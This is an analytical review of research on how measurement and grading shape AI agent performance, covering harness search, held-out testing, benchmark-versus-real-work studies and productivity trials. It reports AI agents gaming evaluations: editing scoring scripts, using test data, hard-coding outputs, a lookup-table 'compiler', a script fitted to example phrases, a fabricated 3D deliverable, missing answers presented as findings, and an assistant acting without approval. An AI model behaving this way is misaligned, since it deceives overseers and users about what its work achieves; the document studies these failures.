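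When an experiment picks the variant with the highest score, that score usually overstates how good the variant is. Suppose five equally good harnesses each attempt 20 tasks, with a 50% chance of solving each one. The best of the five will score about 63% on average, 13 points higher than its true success rate, purely by luck. *HarnessFlow* (2026) guards against this by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and reporting its score on tasks that the search never used.

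The second set gives this protection only while its results stay out of the search. Shao and colleagues cite the development of EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks with detailed feedback, during which some agents used the feedback to reconstruct the hidden targets.

### Rewriting the harness around a fixed model

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports the clearest success. Xu started with a 49-line harness that had one command-line tool and no way to shorten long outputs or recover from errors. In each of five rounds, a single model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the records and scores, and edited the harness's code. Xu kept every new version that passed some basic engineering checks, whatever its score, so the scores were used only to inform the next rewrite.

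On tasks that the search had never used, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points with the harness it had written, and GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance, and repeating the whole process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol gave results within a point of one another. Both harnesses performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code, the products engineers had built for these models. Scores and run records can therefore replace a good deal of harness engineering, although the starting point was very bare and the search only matched existing products.

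The gains also depended on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained only 1.93 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended up with a worse harness than it started with. All four models had the same training tasks, scoring rules and instructions, so better measurement can't explain why the stronger ones gained more. On five benchmarks not used in the search, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness beat the original by about 12.5 points on average, but most of that came from one benchmark, and scores on the other four hardly changed. Similarly, in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness that an agent improved on three system-optimisation tasks also helped on related tasks and with a second model, but not clearly on unrelated kinds of work.

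Zhang and colleagues cite a method called AHE, which rewrote a harness and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AHE with three models on a repaired version of the benchmark, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the harness was rewritten.

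This does not refute Xu's result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere, and 34 tasks with two runs each are too few to rule out a five-point gain. Their search also used only 45 tasks from one benchmark, while Xu's used 300 from five. A search that uses more varied tasks has less opportunity to fit the quirks of any one task.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked what the gains from harness search consist of. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges, GPT-OSS-20B with an improved harness beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on single attempts. With 64 attempts, however, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller one 56%. Of the 25 points the smaller model gained over its original harness, 21 came from succeeding more often on tasks it could already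 solve occasionally.

Harness search did more when it changed what information the agent could find. HotpotQA tests whether a model can combine facts from several articles, and one of its questions is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the agent never retrieved the necessary article in 128 attempts, while with the new one it retrieved the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But on the hard HotpotQA questions, none of the selected harnesses for an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter model with the original harness, however many attempts each had.

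### What a better grader adds

Few experiments vary the quality of the score while keeping everything else the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues came close when they let each model attempt every Terminal-Bench task five times and submit one solution. They compared having the model judge which solution was best with using the benchmark's own tests to select it.

| Method | Average score when the model judges itself | Average score with the benchmark's tests |
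|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Harness search over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

With five attempts, self-judgement added about 4 points and the tests added about 14. The models and tasks were the same, so the difference of roughly ten points came from the better grader. This is good evidence that measurement matters when an agent produces several different solutions. The difference probably overstates what a company could gain, because the tests that picked the solution also determined the final score, so any wrong solution they accepted counted as a success, and because few companies have a finished test for each new job.

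The tests made less difference to harness search. Harness search lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7% when it relied on self-judgement alone. With the tests, it produced a small average gain, even though the search and the final scoring used the same tasks. For command-line work, using the budget for more attempts worked better than using it for a new harness.

Harness search did much better in games with detailed feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, agents must discover the rules of unfamiliar visual games, and they score more for finishing levels in fewer actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its instructions, tools and memory during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents had the same budget of actions whether or not they could rewrite the harness. The games also left more room for improvement than the command-line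 tasks, so detailed feedback may not be the whole reason. The researchers did not examine whether a harness adapted to one game would help in another.

### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

An agent searching for a higher score can also get one by interfering with the evaluation. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and astronomy. In a pilot, the agents worked directly on the original researchers' code and data and reported their own results. They seriously distorted the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. For the main study, Zhong, Li and colleagues separated the agents' work from the scoring.

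| What agents did in the pilot | Safeguard in the main study |
|---|---|
| Reported results on only a favourable part of the test data | A separate agent runs the submitted model on the whole test set |
| Used the test data to choose or tune a model | The working agent receives only training and validation data |
| Changed the metric or the evaluation script | The scoring code is out of the working agent's reach |
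| Wrote fixed outputs into the program or copied old predictions | An auditing agent reads the run record and the submitted files |

The main study covered 20 benchmarks and gave each agent eight graphics processors for 12 hours. The auditors flagged no run for misconduct. Three different AI auditors re-examined half of each agent's runs and also found no misconduct. In a separate check, the auditors had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot.

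The safeguards probably contributed, but the researchers had also cleaned up the code, fixed the data split and reproduced each published result before the agents started. In the pilot, vague metrics and incomplete scripts had made it easy for agents to produce some of the distortions, perhaps without intending to cheat. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of hiding the test data or of adding an auditor.

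On every benchmark, at least one of four agents beat the published result. Picking the best of four on the test data favours lucky results, so the smallest gains, such as 1.1% on one protein benchmark, may be due to chance. Averages for a single agent avoid this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, though two benchmarks account for more than half of that and its median gain was 5.6%. Most improvements came from standard engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or enlarging the model.

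Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents written advice on finding research ideas and managing experiments, along with an hourly reminder to reconsider their approach. Claude Opus's average gain rose to 20.1%, and Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. The scoring had not changed, so something other than its quality had been holding the agents back. But the researchers had written the advice after studying the agents' run records, which is also a form of evaluation, though it helped by diagnosing what went wrong rather than by producing a score.

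### Ninety on the examples, ten on new cases

Even when nobody interferes with the scoring, a search can fail because the score covers too little of the job. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the tasks, five builders each started from written requirements and two example cases. Each builder could submit its work for scoring on those two cases up to ten times per task, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on six new cases. Of the 50 resulting agents, 11 had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but those 11 averaged only 9.9 on the new cases.

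Much of the problem was that the finished agents often failed to complete a run. Of the 270 fully recorded attempts at new cases, 139 stopped with an error, 15 ran out of time and 3 failed in other ways, and all of these scored zero. The other 113 averaged about 27, calculated from the published task scores. These figures cover nearly all the agents built from scratch, but the paper does not break them down for the eleven high scorers. If the same pattern holds for them, preventing every crash would have raised their scores a lot but still left them far below 90.

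A crash can also result from fitting the examples. One builder, Qwen3.6, was supposed to produce an agent that answers questions about databases, but it wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for those requests. Its score on the examples climbed from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On five of the six new requests, the script found none of these phrases and stopped at once, and on the sixth it looked for a table that did not exist. Counting these as execution failures is correct, but they happened because the agent worked only for the examples.

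The new cases also tested requirements that the examples left out. The builders had those requirements in writing but received no score for meeting them. For two of the tasks, the researchers varied the number of scored examples. Going from none to two raised results on new cases by about 30 points. Going from two to four did not help, and the average fell on one task, though there were only three builds per condition.

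In another part of the study, builders improved working agents on five existing benchmarks. The versions they selected gained 13.1 points on the development tasks but only 1.8 on new ones. The researchers found code fitted to the development tasks in 14 of the 25 runs. Luck must account for some of the remaining gap, because builders chose among up to five versions using only 10 to 50 tasks. In 19 runs, the selected version beat the next best by at most one solved task.

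Some improvements were real. One agent scored zero on all 50 development tasks because its requests to the model and the search service lacked a login header. The score alerted the builder to the fault, and the builder traced it and restored the header, a repair that applied to every task. The finished agent scored 46% on new tasks, compared with 18% for the agent the builder had started from.

### When the visible tests are easier than real use

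Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the same problem for whole programs, from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent sees a description and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. A held-out set then checks the same features in combination. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A reference program for each of the 30 tasks passes both the visible and the held-out tests, so a perfect agent would have no gap between its two scores. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The gap also grew with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though length was only a rough predictor.

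In the most extreme example, an agent was building a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The agent later wrote a program that stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the lookup table, as its scoring rule required, and discarded the compiler.

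Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping results could not handle columns from two joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", but ordinary bugs can also produce it. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time. It will pass 90% of visible tests that each use one feature, but only 0.9⁵ = 59% of held-out tests that combine five. That is a gap of 31 points, even though the agent has not tried to cheat.

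The researchers also added visible tests that combine features, to see whether a better score would solve the problem. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the right feedback, and may not help when the work is too hard for it. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better program, because harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

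Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed about as many visible tests as weaker models but more of the held-out ones, so a flawed score did less harm when the model was good. A longer search did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the gap widened. *EMHO* (2026), which improves harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, likewise reports several runs in which scores on the search tasks held steady or kept rising while scores on held-out tasks levelled off or fell.

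### Training the model on the score

Training can also improve a measurement without improving the behaviour behind it. Zhao and colleagues cite the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which found that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models used exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Penalising visible cheating may only hide it. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 runs and mentions them in its written reasoning in 20. If developers penalise those mentions, the model may still take shortcuts in 30 runs but mention them in only 5. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 75% improvement even though the model took as many as before, and its reasoning would be less useful for finding the rest.

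Even a genuine gain may be narrower than it looks, as with the harness search on LawBench. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved models' results on single attempts, but the advantage over the original models could shrink or reverse when both had many attempts. Other studies they cite found that training increased the range of tasks a model could solve. In one set of controlled experiments, whether this happened depended on the model's earlier training data and the difficulty of the new training tasks.

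Hiding the test questions is not always enough, because a model trained on very similar tasks may do well on the test and poorly elsewhere. The new cases in AgentSWE exposed the database script's flaws because they covered requirements missing from the two examples. The script might have passed cases that closely resembled those examples.

### Proofs, enzymes and training data

In mathematics, a proof checker removes most of these difficulties. Some human proofs run to thousands of pages, and specialists can need years to check them. If AI agents write such a proof in a form a program can check, nobody has to read all of it to accept the result. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend, which is far less work.

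In biology, by contrast, finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme does takes laboratory work, although a computer can quickly score millions of DNA sequences for their resemblance to known enzymes. An automated search for useful enzymes therefore has to optimise an indirect measure and wait for experiments to show whether that measure was a good one. The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested could improve protein models within 12 hours only because scientists had already collected the data needed to score the models.

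This contrast fits Wei's rule that AI improves fastest at work that is easy to verify. But mathematics and programming also have unusually good training data, including vast amounts of public code and large libraries of formal proofs. This data might explain most of the models' strength in these fields, and easy checking only a small part.

Comparing fields can't separate the two explanations, since fields with good training data also tend to have easy checking. Good data is also partly a result of easy checking, because a solution that a checker confirms is correct can become training data for the next model. To separate the explanations, researchers would need fields with plenty of good text but no reliable check, such as literary criticism, and fields with a clear score but few examples.

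The experiments with a fixed model avoid part of this problem. Replacing self-judgement with the Terminal-Bench tests improved the best of five attempts by about ten points, with no change in the training data. Easy checking therefore has an effect of its own, at least when an agent can make several attempts. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest this, since the games gave clear feedback and the agents improved greatly even though the games were unfamiliar to the models. Neither result shows how much of AI's lead in mathematics and code comes from checking and how much from data.

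Checking each answer perfectly also does not guarantee that the agent is good. In a version of AgentSWE with more time per case, one builder produced a theorem-proving agent that scored 100 on the two examples but succeeded on only one of six new cases.

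## Comparisons of test scores with results in real use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and wrote the rules for success. People who use agents at work need to know whether a higher score predicts more useful work for someone who didn't help design the test. A score can mislead them about whether an agent can do a job at all, or about which of two agents would do it better.

### How easy grading skews the choice of tasks

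Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade easily, and those tasks are not a random sample of the work people do in their jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason AI's economic effects seem to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores.

Suppose software can grade 40% of the tasks in a job. Agent A succeeds on 90% of those tasks and 30% of the rest, while Agent B succeeds on 80% and 50%. A benchmark made only of gradable tasks puts A ahead by 10 points. Over the whole job, A succeeds 54% of the time and B 62%, so the benchmark overstates both agents' success rates and ranks them in the wrong order. If success on the two kinds of task always rose together, the benchmark would still overstate both rates but would rank the agents correctly.

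Turning real work into a test also changes the task. OpenAI points out that open-source developers write bug reports and fixes for one another, often during long exchanges. A benchmark typically keeps the report and the final tests but drops the conversation. This omission is one source of the unfair tests described earlier, and it also removes the part of the job where developers find out what a colleague meant.

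### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge (accept into the official code). In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nobody told the maintainers whether a patch was written by a human or an AI agent.

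The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect the reviewers' inconsistent standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the raw rate was 35 points below.

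The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate for the model with a raw rate of 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

When maintainers rejected a patch, they recorded whether it failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written by the project's standards. The reasons differed between models. Maintainers approved hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Claude models but wrote noticeably worse code.

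METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either standard, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the tasks do not vary much in length, so the exact order in the right-hand column is not very reliable. But GPT-5's drop is consistent with the maintainers' comments on its code.

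The study doesn't establish why the agents' patches fell short. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches had been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them. As METR notes, instructions about a project's style might have prevented many of the rejections. The researchers also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A small check found an exception on only one task in 27, but it did not use a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct work. If maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that failed the tests, the real gap is smaller. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

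### Developers timed with and without AI

A patch that needs revision can still save its user time, so rejection rates alone cannot show whether agents make people more productive. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, described in a talk by one of its researchers (Becker, 2025, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real issues from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid the use of AI. When allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

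Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that developers' impressions of time saved are unreliable, but the evidence is narrow because METR (2026) knows of no other study that surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

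The models of the time could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own, which made the slowdown surprising. A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix an issue by hand, or 10 minutes to explain it to an agent and 20 to check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the developer starts again by hand whenever it fails, the expected time in minutes is

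10 + 20 + 60 × (1 − p).

The agent saves time only if p is above 50%. If checking takes 40 minutes, p has to be above 83%. Developers who know their code very well need less time to do the work by hand, which raises the threshold further. Becker suggests that agents may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers can accept their work without much checking, but the trial did not test this.

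METR began a second trial in August 2025, after developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

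The first trial's design had also stopped working. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer doesn't submit those three tasks, the trial measures no saving. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

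For that reason, METR thinks its estimates are likely too low and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also cannot be attributed to better models alone, because the harnesses had changed too and the ten returning developers had chosen to come back.

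METR has since piloted a design that does not require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence for the capability side of the argument, since the stronger model made people faster without any improvement in how they tested its work. But the experiment used only one task, with a result that can be measured by timing the script, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to assess. The experiment also does not show how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

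### Estimating effort from merged code

Researchers can study what developers produce in their ordinary work instead of running an experiment. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 merged changes from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, concentrating on 41 core contributors. Three AI models read each change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

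In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours unassisted. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure represents only about two of 101 contributor-days. Over the later quarters, which have far more data, the share rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2%.

The 8.2% figure depends heavily on the AI judges' estimates. The judges largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. About 25% of contributor-days reached 12 estimated hours, so if the estimates were half the true figures, about 25% of days would have over 24 hours of work. If they were twice the true figures, the share would be below 8%. Such an error would create a rising trend if it grew over time, but not if it stayed constant. The judges had to estimate the time needed to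 reproduce exactly the code that was merged, and agents may write longer code than people do for the same purpose. The estimates could therefore have risen faster than the amount of useful work as agents wrote more of the code.

Even perfect estimates would leave out what the engineers would have done without AI. They would have built less, or something simpler, instead of writing the same code by hand. METR makes this point in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), which distinguishes between the gain on tasks people would have done anyway, the gain on tasks they take on because of AI, and the gain in value. If an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken 30 hours by hand, the judges will count 30 hours of work. But if nobody would have built the dashboard without AI, the company has gained only what the dashboard is worth, which may be very little.

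Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. They are consistent with a growing benefit from AI, but more staff time, a change in the kind of work, or the merging of smaller tasks could also contribute to the rise. One advantage of the figures over benchmark scores is that the project's own maintainers had accepted every change.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether agents can produce work a customer would pay for. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of the professional who was paid for the project. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the benchmark has 240 projects, with a median of 11.5 hours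 of human work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 satisfied evaluators on 15.8% of freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's launch, less than a year earlier, scored 2.5%. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Both benchmarks ranked Fable 5 above OpenAI's model, but the coding scores did not indicate how often agents would succeed on the freelance projects, where Fable 5's success rate was about a fifth of its SWE-Bench Pro score.

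Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two agents had $50, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Each company's models also ran in that company's own harness. The index therefore compares complete agents, and the gap cannot be attributed to the models alone. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by five projects out of 240, which could easily be due to chance.

The order of closely matched models is less consistent across tests. Hong and colleagues gave six models tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. There were 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. On Epoch AI's index of software-engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads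 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering did not appear on the office tasks, although 11 tasks are too few to detect a small advantage.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of professional work, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly on software engineering. A company that chose a model for such work by coding score alone might have passed it over. The benchmark's designers picked the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, so the overall ranking reflects their judgement about which work is valuable.

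These comparisons suggest that coding benchmarks can identify a much stronger agent but are unreliable for choosing between the top two or three. The benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether an agent is good enough to work alone. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% on a task as a failure, because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer models, including the two that led Epoch AI's general capability index, still fell short of the employee standard.

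The same standard also shows when an agent is ready. Epoch AI's staff removed the task of making a basic chart from the test, which is based on their own tasks, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. They now partly automate that step in their daily work. They could not have learned from a public ranking that the agent was ready for this task.

Such tests are expensive because people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was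 crude and unfinished. Discovering this requires opening the 3D model in design software, which AI judges can't yet do reliably.

### When checking becomes the limit

Companies face the same burden whenever agents produce work faster than people can check it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose less than coding productivity did. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

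Suppose a change takes three days to write and two to review. If an agent doubles the speed of writing, the total falls from five days to three and a half. If the agent's code also takes half a day longer to review, the total is four days, so the whole process is only 1.25 times as fast. A better agent could shorten the review by writing clearer code. Better automatic tests could also do so by catching faults beforehand. Chen and Stratton's result shows that checking holds firms back, but it does not show which of these remedies would work better. Their comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in parallel, which would be false if, for example, firms adopt agents just as they take on more difficult projects.

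*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a single project in which Weber, a university teacher with a background in software engineering, used an AI assistant to build a grading program. The program proposes a grade for each exam answer, and the teacher can accept or change it. Weber wrote no code by hand. The first version took three working days, and she used it to grade a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers.

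The automatic tests missed several faults. One feature sometimes returned nothing because a length limit had cut off the language model's reply, but the tests used a stand-in for the model whose replies were never cut off. In the most serious case, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests still passed, and Weber noticed the fault on the screen. There were many tests for the parts of the program that were easy to test, but few for how it worked with a real browser or language model.

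Weber and colleagues distinguish checks that are difficult from checks that people neglect. A check is difficult when nobody can get a trustworthy answer quickly or cheaply, for instance when only a long study with real users would show whether a product works. A neglected check is feasible, but nobody does it, or it tests the wrong thing. Checking was unusually easy in this project because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading. The main problem was neglect. On one day the assistant made a long series of changes without stopping for approval, and only 5 of 39 code changes came with the written specification the process required. After Weber blocked the assistant from changing the main version of the program directly, 22 of 27 changes had a specification and 26 had a test.

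The distinction matters for the claim about measurement because the two problems have different remedies. A team whose checks take a lot of resources needs a better or less demanding way to judge the work. A team that neglects its checks can gain a lot by making them compulsory, but any competitor could do the same. Even a compulsory check can fail if people defer to the assistant. When Weber proposed gathering the scoring rules in one place, the assistant advised against it and she agreed. Copies of the rules later became inconsistent, which caused about fifteen screens to show wrong or empty results.

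Weber and colleagues call their before-and-after figures anecdotal. The developer was the paper's first author, and she was gaining experience throughout, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the block. A second program, which she built with the same precautions from the start, did not have the same problems, but without a similar project that left the precautions out, nobody can say how much they contributed. The figures also count specifications and tests, which are evidence of a careful process, not of fewer faults in the program.

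### Prescriptions under decreasing supervision

A regulator could also make checking an AI system's decisions a condition of using it. Suppose the regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, under supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

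Such a scheme would test the system on actual patients rather than invented cases, and would limit harm while little is known about the system. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, the upper bound would be about 0.6%. These bounds assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the physicians notice every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice before making up their own mind may approve a prescription they would not have written.

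Physicians would have to rely on the weekly samples to detect any later deterioration, and larger samples would reveal it sooner. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in any one week and a 91% chance over 12 weeks. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too long for a potentially fatal drug.

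The reviews would show how often physicians agree with the AI, but not whether it treats acne better than a doctor would. Testing that would require a comparison group, ideally with patients randomly assigned to the AI or a doctor, and a record of whose skin improved. If physicians review only the prescriptions the AI issues, they will also miss patients it wrongly turned away, much as an audit of passing runs misses correct runs that were marked as failures. And if the developer replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, the early reviews will cover a system no longer in use, and the new model won't get the same scrutiny unless close supervision starts again.

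## Surveys, market data and institutional decisions

A company that tests its agents well may also have better engineers and more money than its rivals. To show that the testing itself helps agents succeed, researchers would have to compare the success of agents at organisations that test differently but are otherwise alike. Practitioner surveys rarely make this comparison, but they do show how teams with working agents test them.

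### How teams with working agents test them

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the researchers found the first ones through their professional contacts.

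The survey's most quoted finding is that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% said they used a model as a judge. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that have people check the agent's work, but some of those teams may depend primarily on other methods.

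Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with expert answers, and four built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The interviews show why benchmarks are scarce. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A team that builds voice agents has to fit each one to a client's tools and local way of speaking, so a test written for one client is little use for the next. Feedback can also be slow. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments, and the team learns of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Teams that build coding agents were a rare exception, because they can compile the code and run tests within minutes.

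Many teams make up for weak tests by limiting what the agent may do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in. One interviewed team lets its agent write bug reports but not change the running system. An agent needs less testing in advance if an expert reviews its every suggestion than if it runs unsupervised overnight, but the expert must then keep spending time on reviews. Such limits can make a product more dependable, as can better measurement and a better model.

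The study covers only agents that reached users, so it can't show whether benchmarks help. Suppose 20 of 200 teams with a benchmark succeed in deploying an agent, and 60 of 1,200 teams without one do. Three-quarters of the successful teams have no benchmark, as in the interviews, yet teams with a benchmark succeed twice as often (10% against 5%). If each group instead had 600 teams and the same number of successes, three-quarters of the successful teams would still have no benchmark, but teams with one would succeed only a third as often. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data on the teams that failed.

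### Reported importance and measured effect

*What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a more recent survey by Prolific of more than 320 practitioners, of whom 121 had enough hands-on experience to count. About half of those were engineers or researchers, and over a fifth ran AI systems at scale. Asked which human contributions they relied on most, 47% named the design of evaluation methods, the most common answer.

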